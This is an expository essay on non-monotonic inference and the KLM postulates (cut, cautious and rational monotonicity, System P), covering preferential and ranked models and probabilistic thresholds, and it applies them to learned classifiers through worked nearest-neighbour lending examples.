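# Non-monotonic inference and cautious monotonicity for learned classifiers

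## Why adding information can remove a conclusion

Non-monotonic inference is reasoning in which new information can remove a conclusion. In the standard example, someone who knows that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then drops that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, point out that learning this gives no reason to doubt that most birds fly or that Tweety is a bird.

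Programs that learn from examples behave the same way. A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. Usually, a learning algorithm produces the classifier from a training set, which is a list of past inputs, each paired with the label that someone observed or assigned. When more examples arrive, the operator adds them to the training set and runs the algorithm again, which is called retraining. The new classifier replaces the old one and may make different predictions for the same inputs.

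Adding a training example can reverse a classifier's prediction even when all the earlier examples are kept. Suppose a lender uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new applicant the label of the past borrower with the closest debt-to-income ratio. The lender has two borrowers on file, one with a ratio of 20% who repaid and one with a ratio of 60% who defaulted. A new applicant has a ratio of 45%, which is 15 points from the defaulter and 25 from the repayer, so the classifier predicts default. The lender then adds a third borrower, who had a ratio of 42% and repaid. This borrower is only 3 points from the applicant, so the classifier now predicts repayment.

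### Monotonic and non-monotonic inference

The premises are the information a system starts from, and the conclusions are what it infers from them. The system's inference relation pairs each set of premises with the conclusions the system draws from it. Logicians write D |~ p for "from the premises D, the system concludes p". In the Tweety example, D contains the rule about birds and the facts about Tweety. For the loan classifier, D is the training set and p is a statement such as "an applicant at 45% will default".

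An inference relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. That is, if D |~ p and E contains everything in D, then E |~ p. The relation is non-monotonic if this fails even once. A classifier is therefore non-monotonic whether retraining reverses one prediction in a million or half of them.

Classical deduction, the kind mathematicians use in proofs, is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. John McCarthy gave a short argument for this in *Circumscription* (1980). He describes a proof as a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. If we add premises, every sentence in the sequence still qualifies, so the old proof is also a proof from the larger set. The same holds if we think about truth instead of proofs. Premises entail a sentence when it is true in every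 possible situation (logicians say "model") that fits the premises. An extra premise can only rule out some of these situations, so the sentence is still true in all that remain.

In deduction, adding premises never removes a conclusion, which causes trouble when rules have exceptions. Take "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", then add "Tweety is a penguin" and "no penguin flies". Classical logic now proves both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not, and anything follows from a contradiction. The natural repair is to weaken the rule. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, rewrite the rule that university professors teach as "every professor who is not abnormal teaches". The rewritten rule is true but almost useless. To apply it to a particular Professor Jones, one must first prove that she is not abnormal, which means ruling out that she chairs her department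 (chairs do not teach, in their example) and every other exception, including those nobody has thought of. People apply the rule to Professor Jones knowing only that she is a professor.

### Why the loss is often right

In non-monotonic inference, a reasoner can draw a conclusion that its premises don't guarantee, as long as it has no information to the contrary. The conclusion depends on that absence as well as on the premises, so if contrary information arrives, keeping the conclusion would be a mistake.

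McCarthy's example is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and after that a winged horse. Ordinary readers never propose such solutions, because they assume that the objects in the story are the only relevant ones. If the text did mention a bridge, they would have to withdraw the conclusion that there is none, and McCarthy calls this behaviour "just what we want for this kind of problem".

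The same pattern occurs in databases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a travel agent finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that none exists. The agent assumes the database is complete. If an airline then opens the route and the database lists it, an agent who kept the earlier answer would be wrong.

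Brewka and colleagues explain the loss of a conclusion in terms of which situations are most normal. A default reasoner draws whatever conclusions hold in the most normal situations that fit the premises. New information may rule out all of these situations. The reasoner then uses the most normal situations that remain, which it previously ignored, and the old conclusion may not hold in them.

The loan classifier fits the description. Its prediction for the 45% applicant depended on the borrower at 60% being the nearest on file, which means that the training set contained no nearer example. Learning algorithms that work quite differently also depend on something being absent. Many of them choose, from many candidate rules, the one that fits the training examples best, which means that no other rule fits better. A new example can make another rule fit better, which changes every prediction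 on which the two rules differ.

McCarthy considered replacing conclusions with probabilities and rejected the idea. He argued that the missionaries' situation has no probability that one could take seriously, and that people settle on the normal reading before they list the alternatives. This objection is weaker for a lender, who can compute frequencies from records. But probabilities do not restore monotonicity once somebody acts on them. Suppose nine birds in ten fly, no penguin does, and a system concludes whatever has a probability above 80%. It concludes that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, but drops that conclusion when told that Tweety is also a penguin. A classifier that outputs probabilities and then applies a cut-off can lose conclusions in the same way.

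Suppose the lender's third borrower had repaid with a ratio of 35% instead of 42%. With only two borrowers on file, the classifier already predicted repayment at 35%. Adding this borrower still flips the prediction for the applicant at 45%, who is now 10 points from a repayer and 15 from the defaulter. This loss is harder to defend than the one the 42% borrower caused, because the added example agreed with the classifier. Cautious monotonicity requires that adding something a system already concludes does not remove any of its other conclusions, so it rules out this loss but allows the earlier one. Whether it should is debatable, because a lender who has watched the 35% borrower repay knows something that the prediction alone did not supply. That defence of the loss is not available if the "repaid" label came from the classifier itself.

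### From default rules to inference relations

Artificial intelligence researchers took up non-monotonic inference because they wanted programs with common sense. Brewka and colleagues trace this work to a 1972 paper by Erik Sandewall, written when some people thought logic was irrelevant to AI because it could not withdraw a conclusion. Sandewall proposed rules of the form "A and unless B, therefore C", which let a program infer C if it has inferred A and cannot infer B.

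Raymond Reiter's 1978 paper *On Reasoning by Default* surveyed the defaults that AI programs already relied on, such as the travel agent's assumption that whatever the database omits is false. His *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), which became a journal article the next year, gave a general theory and described default conclusions as beliefs that "may well be modified or rejected by subsequent observations". A Reiter default has three parts: something the reasoner must have established, something that must be consistent with its other beliefs, and a conclusion. In the Tweety example, if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, the reasoner concludes that x flies.

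The consistency check is difficult because the beliefs to check against include those that other defaults contribute. Suppose professors normally teach, department chairs normally do not, and Professor Jones is both. Applying either default blocks the other. Reiter's logic yields two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which she teaches and one in which she does not, and the user must decide whether to accept beliefs that appear in either set or only those that appear in both. Some collections of defaults yield no acceptable set.

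McCarthy's circumscription, also from 1980, has no such rules. The reasoner picks a property and assumes that it applies only to the objects that the known facts require it to. Given that A, B and C are blocks, one concludes that they are the only blocks. If one then learns that D is also a block, that conclusion no longer follows. To handle Tweety, one states that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and circumscribes abnormality. Both theories appeared in a 1980 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that included an issue on the new formalisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people now regard that issue as the field's coming of age.

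By the mid-1980s there were several such systems, which worked in very different ways, and there was no common standard for comparing them. Kraus and colleagues later complained that even the name "non-monotonic" gives only a property that the systems lack. The logician Dov Gabbay (1985), in *Theoretical Foundations for Non-Monotonic Reasoning in Expert Systems*, suggested a standard by asking what conditions a relation that infers new information from confirmed information must meet to count as a logic. Kraus and colleagues, who think he was probably the first to take this approach, list his three conditions: every premise is also a conclusion; anything that follows from the premises together with conclusions already drawn from them also follows from the premises alone (cut); and a weakened form of monotonicity holds, which David Makinson renamed cautious monotonicity.

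Kraus and colleagues call this a bold step because the inventors of some existing systems had never meant to define an inference relation, and David Israel soon objected for that reason. Gabbay's conditions concern only premises and conclusions, so they can be applied to any system that derives one from the other, however it works internally. Guilherme Paulino-Passos and Francesca Toni, at Imperial College London, applied them to a classifier that reasons from past cases, beginning with *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020).

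### More facts about a case, or more examples

"Adding information" becomes ambiguous when we move from logic to classifiers. It can mean learning more about the case being classified, as when we find out that Tweety is a penguin, or adding examples to the training set, as when the lender records another borrower.

*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) describes a toy legal system whose classifier presumes that a defendant is not guilty. A past case can override the presumption if all its facts are also present in the new case, and a more detailed past case overrides a less detailed one. At first the file holds a single case, a homicide with a guilty verdict. Then a defendant who killed in self-defence comes to trial. The file contains nothing about self-defence, so the classifier predicts guilty.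 The court acquits the defendant and adds the acquittal to the file.

| Past cases on file | Prediction for "homicide" | Prediction for "homicide, in self-defence" |
|---|---|---|
| One conviction for homicide | guilty | guilty |
| The same, plus the acquittal | guilty | not guilty |

Across the bottom row, the file stays the same, and adding a fact to the description of the defendant removes the conclusion "guilty". Down the last column, the description stays the same, and adding an example to the file also removes the conclusion. In the top row, the extra fact makes no difference because no past case gives it any weight.

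Logicians mostly had the first kind of addition in mind, new facts about the situation at hand. Kraus and colleagues separate general knowledge, such as that birds normally fly, from information about the situation, such as that Tweety is a bird. In their notation, the situation is written to the left of the |~ sign, and the general knowledge stays fixed in the background. A training set plays the role of general knowledge, so retraining changes what they held fixed. An argument that a postulate is sensible for facts about Tweety therefore does not automatically show that it is sensible for training examples. For the operator of a classifier, though, the training set is the part that grows, often every day, and each addition can change predictions about people and things that are not in the new examples.

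### Other uses of "monotonic"

Machine-learning papers also use "monotonic" for two other properties. In credit scoring, for instance, a model is monotonic if its prediction moves in only one direction as an input feature rises, so that a higher debt-to-income ratio never lowers the predicted risk of default. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) uses the word this way. In the study of learning curves, which plot a model's error against the amount of training data, a curve is monotone if error only falls as data accumulates. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of such curves, uses this sense. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) defines "risk monotonicity" as the same property for the expected error, averaged over possible training sets, and standard learning algorithms can violate it. In logic, and wherever the word describes inference,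 it means that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

In the lender's file, the three properties do not occur together. With borrowers at 20% and 60%, the classifier predicts default for every ratio above 40%. After the lender adds the 42% borrower, it predicts default only above 51%. Both versions are monotonic in the credit-scoring sense, since a higher ratio never turns a predicted default into a predicted repayment, but the new version no longer predicts default for applicants between 40% and 51%. Suppose that borrowers actually default exactly when their ratio exceeds 44%. The old version misjudged applicants between 40% and 44%, and the new one misjudges a wider band, between 44% and 51%, although the added example was accurate. The lender therefore had good reason to withdraw its prediction that the applicant at 45% would default, even though that prediction was true.

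## The postulates and what each one guarantees

Kraus and colleagues kept Gabbay's three conditions (reflexivity, cut and cautious monotonicity) and also argued for a stronger one, rational monotonicity. Such conditions, which logicians call postulates, constrain the relation as a whole by requiring that if certain conclusions follow from certain premises, some other conclusion must follow too. Below, D + p means the premises D with p added.

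### Cut, cautious monotonicity and cumulativity

Reflexivity makes every premise a conclusion:

If p is in D, then D |~ p.

Given the premise "Tweety is a bird", a system must conclude that Tweety is a bird. Every non-monotonic system that Kraus and colleagues knew of met this condition. They suspected that an inference relation that doesn't meet it describes how a theory changes rather than what follows from it.

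Cut concerns conclusions that a system reaches in two steps:

If D |~ p and D + p |~ q, then D |~ q.

Kraus and colleagues illustrate cut with a horse called Fireball. Suppose someone expects rain tonight, and thinks that if it rains, Fireball will normally win tomorrow's race. By cut, this person should already expect Fireball to win. Cut guarantees that adding a conclusion to the premises it was drawn from brings in no new conclusions.

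Cautious monotonicity guarantees that adding one's own conclusion removes none:

If D |~ p and D |~ q, then D + p |~ q.

Suppose a person expects rain tonight and, separately, expects Fireball to win the race. By cautious monotonicity, they should still expect Fireball to win once it starts to rain. Kraus and colleagues endorse Gabbay's argument that if some information D is reason enough to believe q, and D also leads one to expect p, then D and p together should still be reason enough to believe q. The argument does not extend to surprises. If the person had expected a dry night, rain could well change their mind about the race, which cautious monotonicity allows and full monotonicity would forbid.

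Cumulativity is cut and cautious monotonicity together:

If D |~ p, then D and D + p have exactly the same conclusions.

Adding the lender's 35% borrower violates both halves of this, since it removed the conclusion "an applicant at 45% will default" and added "an applicant at 45% will repay". The two halves always fail together for a classifier that gives every input exactly one label, because an input can only lose one label by gaining another. In other systems, one half can hold without the other.

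David Makinson studied cumulative inference in parallel with Kraus and colleagues. His version allows infinite sets of premises, while theirs has finite ones.

### Rational monotonicity and System P

Cautious monotonicity protects conclusions only when the new premise was itself a conclusion. Rational monotonicity protects them whenever the system had not ruled the new premise out:

If D |~ p, and D does not yield not-q, then D + q |~ p.

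Under rational monotonicity, new information can overturn a conclusion only if it contradicts an expectation. Suppose someone expects a party to be great and has no view on whether Peter will come. They should then expect the party to be great even if Peter comes. Kraus and colleagues defend the postulate by its contrapositive, arguing that someone who expects a great party but thinks Peter's presence could well spoil it must expect him to stay away.

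Rational monotonicity covers almost every case of cautious monotonicity. If D yields p, it normally does not also yield not-p, so rational monotonicity applies when p is added as a premise. As Lehmann and Magidor point out in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, cautious monotonicity adds something only when D yields both p and not-p, in which case D yields everything.

Kraus and colleagues' central system, System P (for "preferential"), consists of reflexivity, cut, cautious monotonicity and the first three rules below. The fourth rule follows from the others.

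- Left logical equivalence: premises that are logically equivalent have the same conclusions.
- Right weakening: whatever follows by classical logic from a conclusion is also a conclusion.
- Or: if D + p |~ r and D + q |~ r, then D + "p or q" |~ r. If the party will be great if John comes, and great if Cathy comes, it will be great if at least one of them comes.
- And: if D |~ p and D |~ q, then D |~ "p and q".

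The derivation of And takes three steps. Cautious monotonicity gives D + p |~ q. Since p and q together imply "p and q", cut lets us remove q from the premises, which gives D + p |~ "p and q". A second use of cut removes p, leaving D |~ "p and q". Any system that rejects And must therefore give up at least one of the rules used here, which matters below for probabilities.

Lehmann and Magidor call a relation rational if it satisfies System P and rational monotonicity. They argue that the conclusions drawn from a set of defaults should always form a rational relation.

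### Why preferential models satisfy cautious monotonicity

A preferential model makes precise the idea that a default reasoner considers only the most normal situations. It consists of a set of states, a label for each state that specifies which basic statements are true in it, and a relation, "more normal than", between states. No state is more normal than itself, and if s is more normal than t and t is more normal than u, then s is more normal than u. Some states may not be comparable with each other.

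A state fits D if everything in D is true in it. It is a most normal state for D if it fits D and no other state that fits D is more normal. The model defines an inference relation in which D |~ p if p is true in all the most normal states for D.

The states can be ordinary objects. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (Carr, Leisegang and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to tables of objects and their attributes. One of its tables lists helium, hydrogen and carbon. The rule "every non-metal is a gas" fails because carbon is a solid, but "non-metals are normally gases" holds if the order does not rank carbon among the most normal non-metals.

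The definition needs one more condition, called smoothness. Any state that fits D must be either a most normal state for D or less normal than one. Every model with finitely many states satisfies this condition.

To prove that these models satisfy cautious monotonicity, suppose D |~ p and D |~ q, and let s be any most normal state for D + p. We need to show that q is true in s.

1. Suppose s were not a most normal state for D. By smoothness, there would be a most normal state t for D that is more normal than s.
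2. Since D |~ p, p is true in t. So t fits D + p and is more normal than s, which contradicts the choice of s.
3. So s is a most normal state for D. Since D |~ q, q is true in s.

The converse also holds. Every most normal state for D fits D + p and is still most normal there, because adding p brings in no new states that could be more normal. D and D + p therefore have the same most normal states, and so the same conclusions. This proves both cut and cautious monotonicity.

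Only the proof of cautious monotonicity uses smoothness. Lehmann and Magidor describe how cautious monotonicity can fail without it. Suppose the states form an endless chain, each with a more normal one below it, and a statement p is true only in the top state. With no premises, the system concludes every statement, including p and not-p, because there is no most normal state in which a statement could be false. If we add p as a premise, only the top state fits, so the system no longer concludes not-p.

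Kraus and colleagues also proved the converse, that for every relation satisfying System P, some preferential model defines exactly that relation. This does not settle whether the rules are good. Kraus and colleagues treat the rules as the main object and the models as a technical tool for studying them, and anyone who rejects cautious monotonicity can reject the models for the same reason.

### What ranking adds

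Preferential models can break rational monotonicity. Makinson found an example with three states, which can be illustrated with a lamp that won't light. The cause is exactly one of a dead bulb, a blown fuse or broken wiring. The reasoner considers a blown fuse more normal than broken wiring, but does not compare a dead bulb with either.

At first, the most normal states are the dead bulb and the blown fuse, so the reasoner concludes that the wiring is fine. It then learns that the fuse is intact. The dead bulb and the broken wiring remain, and neither is more normal than the other, so the reasoner withdraws its conclusion about the wiring. Rational monotonicity forbids this withdrawal because the reasoner had not ruled out an intact fuse.

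In a ranked model, every state has a rank on a single scale, and one state is more normal than another exactly when its rank is lower. The reasoner must now rank the dead bulb. If it ranks the dead bulb no higher than the blown fuse, the dead bulb is more normal than the faulty wiring, and the reasoner still concludes that the wiring is fine after the news about the fuse. If it ranks the dead bulb higher than the blown fuse, it concludes at the outset that the fuse has blown. The news then contradicts that conclusion, so rational monotonicity does not apply.

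The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose D |~ p and D does not yield not-q. Then q is true in some most normal state t for D. In a ranked model, all the most normal states for D have the same rank, which is the lowest among states that fit D. Since t fits D + q, the most normal states for D + q have this rank too. They are therefore all among the most normal states for D, so p is true in them. Lehmann and Magidor also proved the converse, that every rational relation has a ranked model that defines it. Some learning algorithms behave like ranked models, with candidate rules in place of states.

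McCarthy's circumscription satisfies cut and cautious monotonicity, at least when the models are finite, but it can break rational monotonicity. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, a reasoner assumes that objects are not special unless the facts require them to be, and makes no assumption about which objects are beautiful. It concludes that a certain object is not special. It withdraws this conclusion if it learns that the object is special exactly when it is beautiful, since the object may be both. It does the same if it learns that the object is either special or beautiful but not both, since the object may not be beautiful and would then be special. One of these two statements must be true, but the reasoner withdraws its conclusion on learning either one.

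Rational monotonicity also affects how a system handles irrelevant information. Suppose a system has only the default "birds normally fly". It should conclude that green birds normally fly, but this does not follow in System P, because in some preferential models green birds are abnormal and don't fly. A rational relation must conclude either that green birds normally fly or that birds are normally not green. Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting only what holds in every ranked model of the defaults gives exactly the same conclusions as System P, so one has to choose a particular ranked model. They choose the one that treats everything as being as normal as the defaults permit, and call the resulting conclusions the rational closure.

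An algorithm computes the rational closure by sorting the defaults into ranks. For example, the defaults might be "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly". Read as exceptionless rules, these imply that there are no penguins, since a penguin would both fly and not fly. The algorithm therefore treats the two defaults about penguins as exceptional and puts them in a higher rank than "birds fly". To answer a question about a kind of thing, it discards ranks from the lowest upwards until that kind of thing can exist, then applies classical logic to the remaining defaults. For green birds it discards nothing and concludes that they fly. For penguins it discards "birds fly" and concludes that they don't. If the defaults included "birds have wings", the algorithm would discard that too for penguins, so it would not conclude that penguins have wings. Lehmann and Magidor acknowledge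 this limitation.

In *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) encode the sorting as a logic program and report that it runs faster than InfOCF, an existing solver.

### How default logic loses a conclusion

Kraus and colleagues report Makinson's finding that Reiter's default logic satisfies cut but not always cautious monotonicity. It fails even when the reasoner uses only "normal" defaults, in which the thing to check for consistency is the conclusion itself. Two such defaults are enough to show this:

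- Normally, a.
- If a or b, then normally not a.

With no facts, the reasoner can apply only "normally a", because nothing yet establishes "a or b". It concludes a, and "a or b" follows by classical logic. The condition of the other default now holds, but its conclusion, "not a", contradicts a, so the default cannot be applied. The only acceptable set of beliefs, which Reiter calls an extension, contains both a and "a or b".

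If "a or b" is now added as a fact, the reasoner can still begin with "normally a" and reach the same extension as before. But it can also begin with the other default, whose condition now holds from the start. It then concludes not a, and therefore b, and can no longer apply "normally a". There are now two extensions, one with a and one with not a, so a reasoner who accepts only what all extensions contain no longer concludes a.

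The reasoner lost a by adding "a or b" as a fact, which it had been able to conclude only by first accepting a. Once "a or b" is a fact, its dependence on a is no longer recorded. Cumulative default logic, a later variant, deals with the problem by storing each conclusion together with the assumptions used to reach it.

The example shows that a user of default logic cannot assume that storing a conclusion is safe, even if collections containing such defaults are rare. A rule that normally denies a whenever "a or b" holds may seem perverse, but it could end up in a large collection of rules. Such collections usually have many authors, and a default that refers to another default's conclusion does not look strange by itself.

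### Three composers

Stalnaker objected to rational monotonicity in 1994 with an example that Strasser and Antonelli (2024) set out in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. Suppose we believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. We no longer know whether Verdi is Italian or whether Bizet is French, since either belief could be mistaken. But this gives us no reason to doubt that Satie is French, so we keep that belief.

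We also no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, because Verdi may be French. Now suppose we learn that they are. All three composers must then have the same nationality, which could be either French or Italian, so we stop believing that Satie is French. Rational monotonicity requires us to keep that belief, because we had not ruled out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots.

Whether the example succeeds depends on how we compare ways of being wrong. If all three are French, we were wrong only about Verdi. If all three are Italian, we were wrong about both Bizet and Satie. Someone who prefers to give up as few beliefs as possible will conclude that all three are French, and so keep believing that Satie is. Counting mistakes gives every possibility a rank, so this person satisfies rational monotonicity. Stalnaker's reasoner instead treats one possibility as more normal than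 another only if its mistakes are a proper subset of the other's. Being wrong about Verdi and being wrong about Bizet and Satie are then not comparable, so both possibilities remain open.

Both approaches are reasonable, and it would be odd to call someone irrational for refusing to count mistakes about different people as equal. Stalnaker's example is therefore a good argument against requiring rational monotonicity. Philosophers had objected to a similar principle for "if" sentences, and Lehmann and Magidor replied that these objections do not apply to their relation, which concerns what to conclude from given information. Stalnaker's example also concerns what to conclude from given information, so their reply does not answer it.

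Stalnaker's example does not affect cautious monotonicity. After learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, the reasoner had no opinion on whether Verdi and Satie were. Cautious monotonicity would apply only if the reasoner had concluded that they were. A preferential model can describe this reasoner, so the reasoner satisfies all of System P.

### Conclusions that are only probable

Cautious monotonicity fails for a system that concludes whatever is probable enough. Suppose the system accepts a conclusion if its probability, given the premises, is at least 0.9. Of 100 cases, 90 are B, 90 are C and 80 are both, so the system accepts both B and C. If we then add B as a premise, 90 cases remain and 80 of them are C, so the probability of C falls to 80/90, or 0.889. The system withdraws C after learning B, which it had already concluded.

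A lottery with ten tickets and one winner gives the same numbers. Let B be "ticket 1 loses" and C be "ticket 2 loses", each with probability 0.9. If ticket 1 loses, ticket 2 is one of nine remaining tickets, so its probability of losing falls from 0.9 to 8/9. This reasoning is sensible, so the failure is not just a quirk of the numbers.

Cut and And fail as well. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) discusses Henry Kyburg's lottery with a million tickets. It is reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but not that all of them will. In Makinson's own paradox, which makes the same point without numbers, an author believes each statement in a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong.

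*Lossy inference rules and their bounds* reviews the known limits on how much probability each rule can lose. For cautious monotonicity at a threshold of 0.9, at most 10 cases in 100 are not C and at least 90 are B, so at most 10 of the B cases are not C. The probability of C given B is therefore at least 80/90, which makes the example above the worst possible at this threshold. Similar reasoning gives the worst cases for the other rules.

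| Rule | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion, threshold 0.9 | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.800 | 0.9800 |
| Cut | 0.810 | 0.9801 |
| Cautious monotonicity | 0.889 | 0.9899 |

At a threshold of 0.9, using cautious monotonicity once can leave a conclusion's probability about one percentage point below the threshold, while using And once can leave it ten points below. The loss grows when we add many conclusions to the premises at once. In the ten-ticket lottery, the system accepts "this ticket loses" for every ticket, but if we add this conclusion to the premises for tickets 1 to 9, ticket 10 is certain to win.

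James Hawthorne and Makinson studied a weaker rule that survives, which Makinson calls very cautious monotony:

If A |~ "B and C", then A + B |~ C.

The proof takes one line. The probability of C given A and B is P(A and B and C) / P(A and B). Replacing the denominator by P(A), which is at least as large, can only make the fraction smaller, and the result is P(A and B and C) / P(A), the probability of "B and C" given A. This was already at or above the threshold, so the probability of C given A and B is too. (If P(A and B) is zero, the definition counts every conclusion as accepted.)

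The weaker rule applies only when the system accepts "B and C" as a single conclusion, not just B and C separately. In the example with 100 cases, "B and C" has a probability of only 0.8, so the rule does not apply. In System P, the rule is equivalent to cautious monotonicity, because And lets the system combine B and C into one accepted conclusion. Cautious monotonicity fails for thresholds because they do not satisfy And.

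Very cautious monotony is part of System O, a set of rules Hawthorne proposed for this kind of reasoning. In 2007 he and Makinson conjectured that every finite-premise rule valid for thresholds follows from System O. Makinson reports that Paris and Simmonds refuted this in 2009 by finding infinitely many valid rules that do not follow from it. The logic of thresholds is therefore harder to specify exactly than the logic of preferential models.

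Ernest Adams interpreted defaults as probabilities in a way that keeps cautious monotonicity. He let the probabilities of the given defaults approach 1 instead of fixing a threshold. A new default follows from them if its probability must then approach 1 too. In the table, the lowest possible probability for each rule approaches 1 as the threshold does, so And, cut and cautious monotonicity all hold under this interpretation.

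Lehmann and Magidor connect this interpretation to ranked models. In a model with finitely many states, they give each rank a total probability that is a tiny fraction ε of the total for the rank below it. When ε is close to zero, nearly all the probability of D lies in the most normal states that satisfy D. The conclusions of D are exactly the statements whose probability given D approaches 1 as ε approaches zero. They use this construction to give a new proof of Adams's result that his interpretation yields the same conclusions as System P for any finite, consistent set of defaults. They also show that if probabilities can differ by infinitely small amounts, the resulting relations are always rational.

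This restores cautious monotonicity, but only for default rules that have almost no exceptions. A lender's rule of rejecting applicants with a 90% chance of not repaying has too many exceptions for this to apply. Probability theory does not guarantee cautious monotonicity for such a rule, and a system that satisfies it will sometimes keep a conclusion whose probability has dropped slightly below the threshold.

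### Storing conclusions and using them again

Cumulativity is useful in practice because it saves work. As Kraus and colleagues note, we constantly learn new facts and want to change as few of our beliefs as possible. When a cumulative system learns something it expected, its conclusions stay the same, so it doesn't need to recompute them. It can also store its conclusions and use them as premises later, as mathematicians reuse a theorem without proving it again.

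The order in which a cumulative system stores its conclusions does not affect what it concludes. Suppose D yields both p and q. Adding p to D leaves the conclusions the same, so q is still among them, and adding q then changes nothing. Adding q before p gives the same result.

The lender's nearest-neighbour classifier shows what happens without this guarantee. The lender has one borrower on file at 20% who repaid and one at 60% who defaulted. Two applicants arrive, at 35% and 45%, and the lender adds each prediction to the file as if it were an observed outcome.

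| Order of applicants | Prediction at 35% | Prediction at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% first, then 45% | repay | repay |
| 45% first, then 35% | default | default |

In the first order, the classifier predicts repayment for the applicant at 35%, and this stored prediction becomes the nearest example to the applicant at 45%. In the second, it predicts default for the applicant at 45%, and that prediction becomes the nearest example to the applicant at 35%. The predictions for both applicants depend on who applied first, even though the lender has learned nothing about either of them.

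Some people object that a tentative conclusion is less secure than a fact, so a system should not treat the two alike. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that this view is reasonable, and that Gabbay himself later suggested replacing cut with a weaker rule. The table of worst cases supports the objection, because cut lets a system ignore the probability that can be lost at each step. If p has probability 0.9, and q has probability 0.9 given p, then q may have a probability of only 0.81, and each further step can lower the probability again.

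Makinson describes the usual defence of ignoring it as "quick and dirty" reasoning. People have limited time and often cannot attach numbers to their beliefs, so they treat an accepted conclusion as certain until something overturns it. He finds this too coarse, because people can often keep track of how confident they are, and it is foolish not to when they can.

The objection has less force against cautious monotonicity. If somebody observes p, then p is a fact, and the worry about tentative conclusions does not arise. If the system merely concluded p and stored it, p is less secure than a fact, but storing it in a cumulative system adds no new errors, because the other conclusions stay the same. If p is false, the system was already wrong about p before storing it. A system that is not cumulative lacks this protection, so it needs to record which of its premises are its own conclusions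 and either give them less weight than facts or leave them out when it draws new conclusions.

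## Writing a classifier as an inference relation

The postulates constrain premises and conclusions, so applying them to a classifier first requires deciding which of its parts play those roles. Paulino-Passos and Toni did this in 2020 for any program that learns labels from examples, not only for their own case-based classifier. They treat a classifier as a function C, where C(D, x) is the label it gives input x after training on the set D. C therefore includes the learning algorithm, and retraining changes D but not C.

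A premise is a labelled example (x, y), which pairs an input x with a label y. A conclusion is either a labelled example or the denial of one, not-(x, y). Two rules define the inference relation:

- D |~ (x, y) if C(D, x) = y.
- D |~ not-(x, y) if C(D, x) is a label other than y.

For the lender's first two borrowers, D is {(20, repay), (60, default)}. The nearest-neighbour classifier predicts default at 45%, so D |~ (45, default) and D |~ not-(45, repay).

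This language is much less expressive than the one the logicians used. It has no "and" or "or", so the System P rules about those words do not apply. Denials can be conclusions but never premises, because a training set lists the labels that inputs have, not the ones they lack.

Reflexivity makes sense in this language, but many classifiers violate it. Suppose one borrower at 30% repaid and another at 30% defaulted. Both examples are premises, but the classifier can return only one label for 30%. A classifier with a single cut-off will also mislabel some of its training examples if no cut-off separates the two labels. Reflexivity is the first of Gabbay's three conditions for a logic, so these classifiers don't count as logics by his definition. The results below don't use reflexivity, so they still hold for them.

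### Four postulates become one

Full monotonicity is too strong a requirement for a classifier that always gives exactly one label, because it forces the classifier to make the same predictions whatever data it trains on. If adding data never removes a conclusion, then training on the union of any two sets D and E must give each input both the label it gets from training on D and the label it gets from training on E. Each input gets only one label, so these two labels must be the same.

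Weaker postulates leave room for learning. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that for any classifier that always gives exactly one label, cautious monotonicity, cut, cumulativity and rational monotonicity are the same condition. The proof rests on two facts:

- Completeness: for every example (x, y), D yields either (x, y) or not-(x, y). The classifier gives x some label, and that label either is y or isn't.
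- Consistency: D never yields both, because the classifier gives x only one label.

In the proof, p is a labelled example, since it has to serve as a premise, and q is any conclusion. If q is itself a denial, such as not-(x, y), then not-q is (x, y). To show that cautious monotonicity implies cut:

1. Suppose D |~ p and D + p |~ q. Cut requires that D |~ q.
2. If D did not yield q, it would yield not-q, by completeness.
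3. D would then yield both p and not-q, so by cautious monotonicity D + p |~ not-q.
4. But D + p |~ q, and by consistency no training set yields both q and not-q. So D |~ q.

(The printed proof places the contradiction at D, but it arises at D + p.) The other direction is similar. Suppose D yields p and q, and D + p does not yield q. By completeness D + p yields not-q, so by cut D yields not-q, which contradicts the assumption that D yields q. Cut and cautious monotonicity are therefore equivalent, and each is equivalent to cumulativity.

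Rational monotonicity applies when D has not ruled out the new premise q. By completeness, a classifier that has not ruled out q has concluded it, and by consistency the converse holds. So rational monotonicity applies in exactly the same cases as cautious monotonicity and imposes the same requirement.

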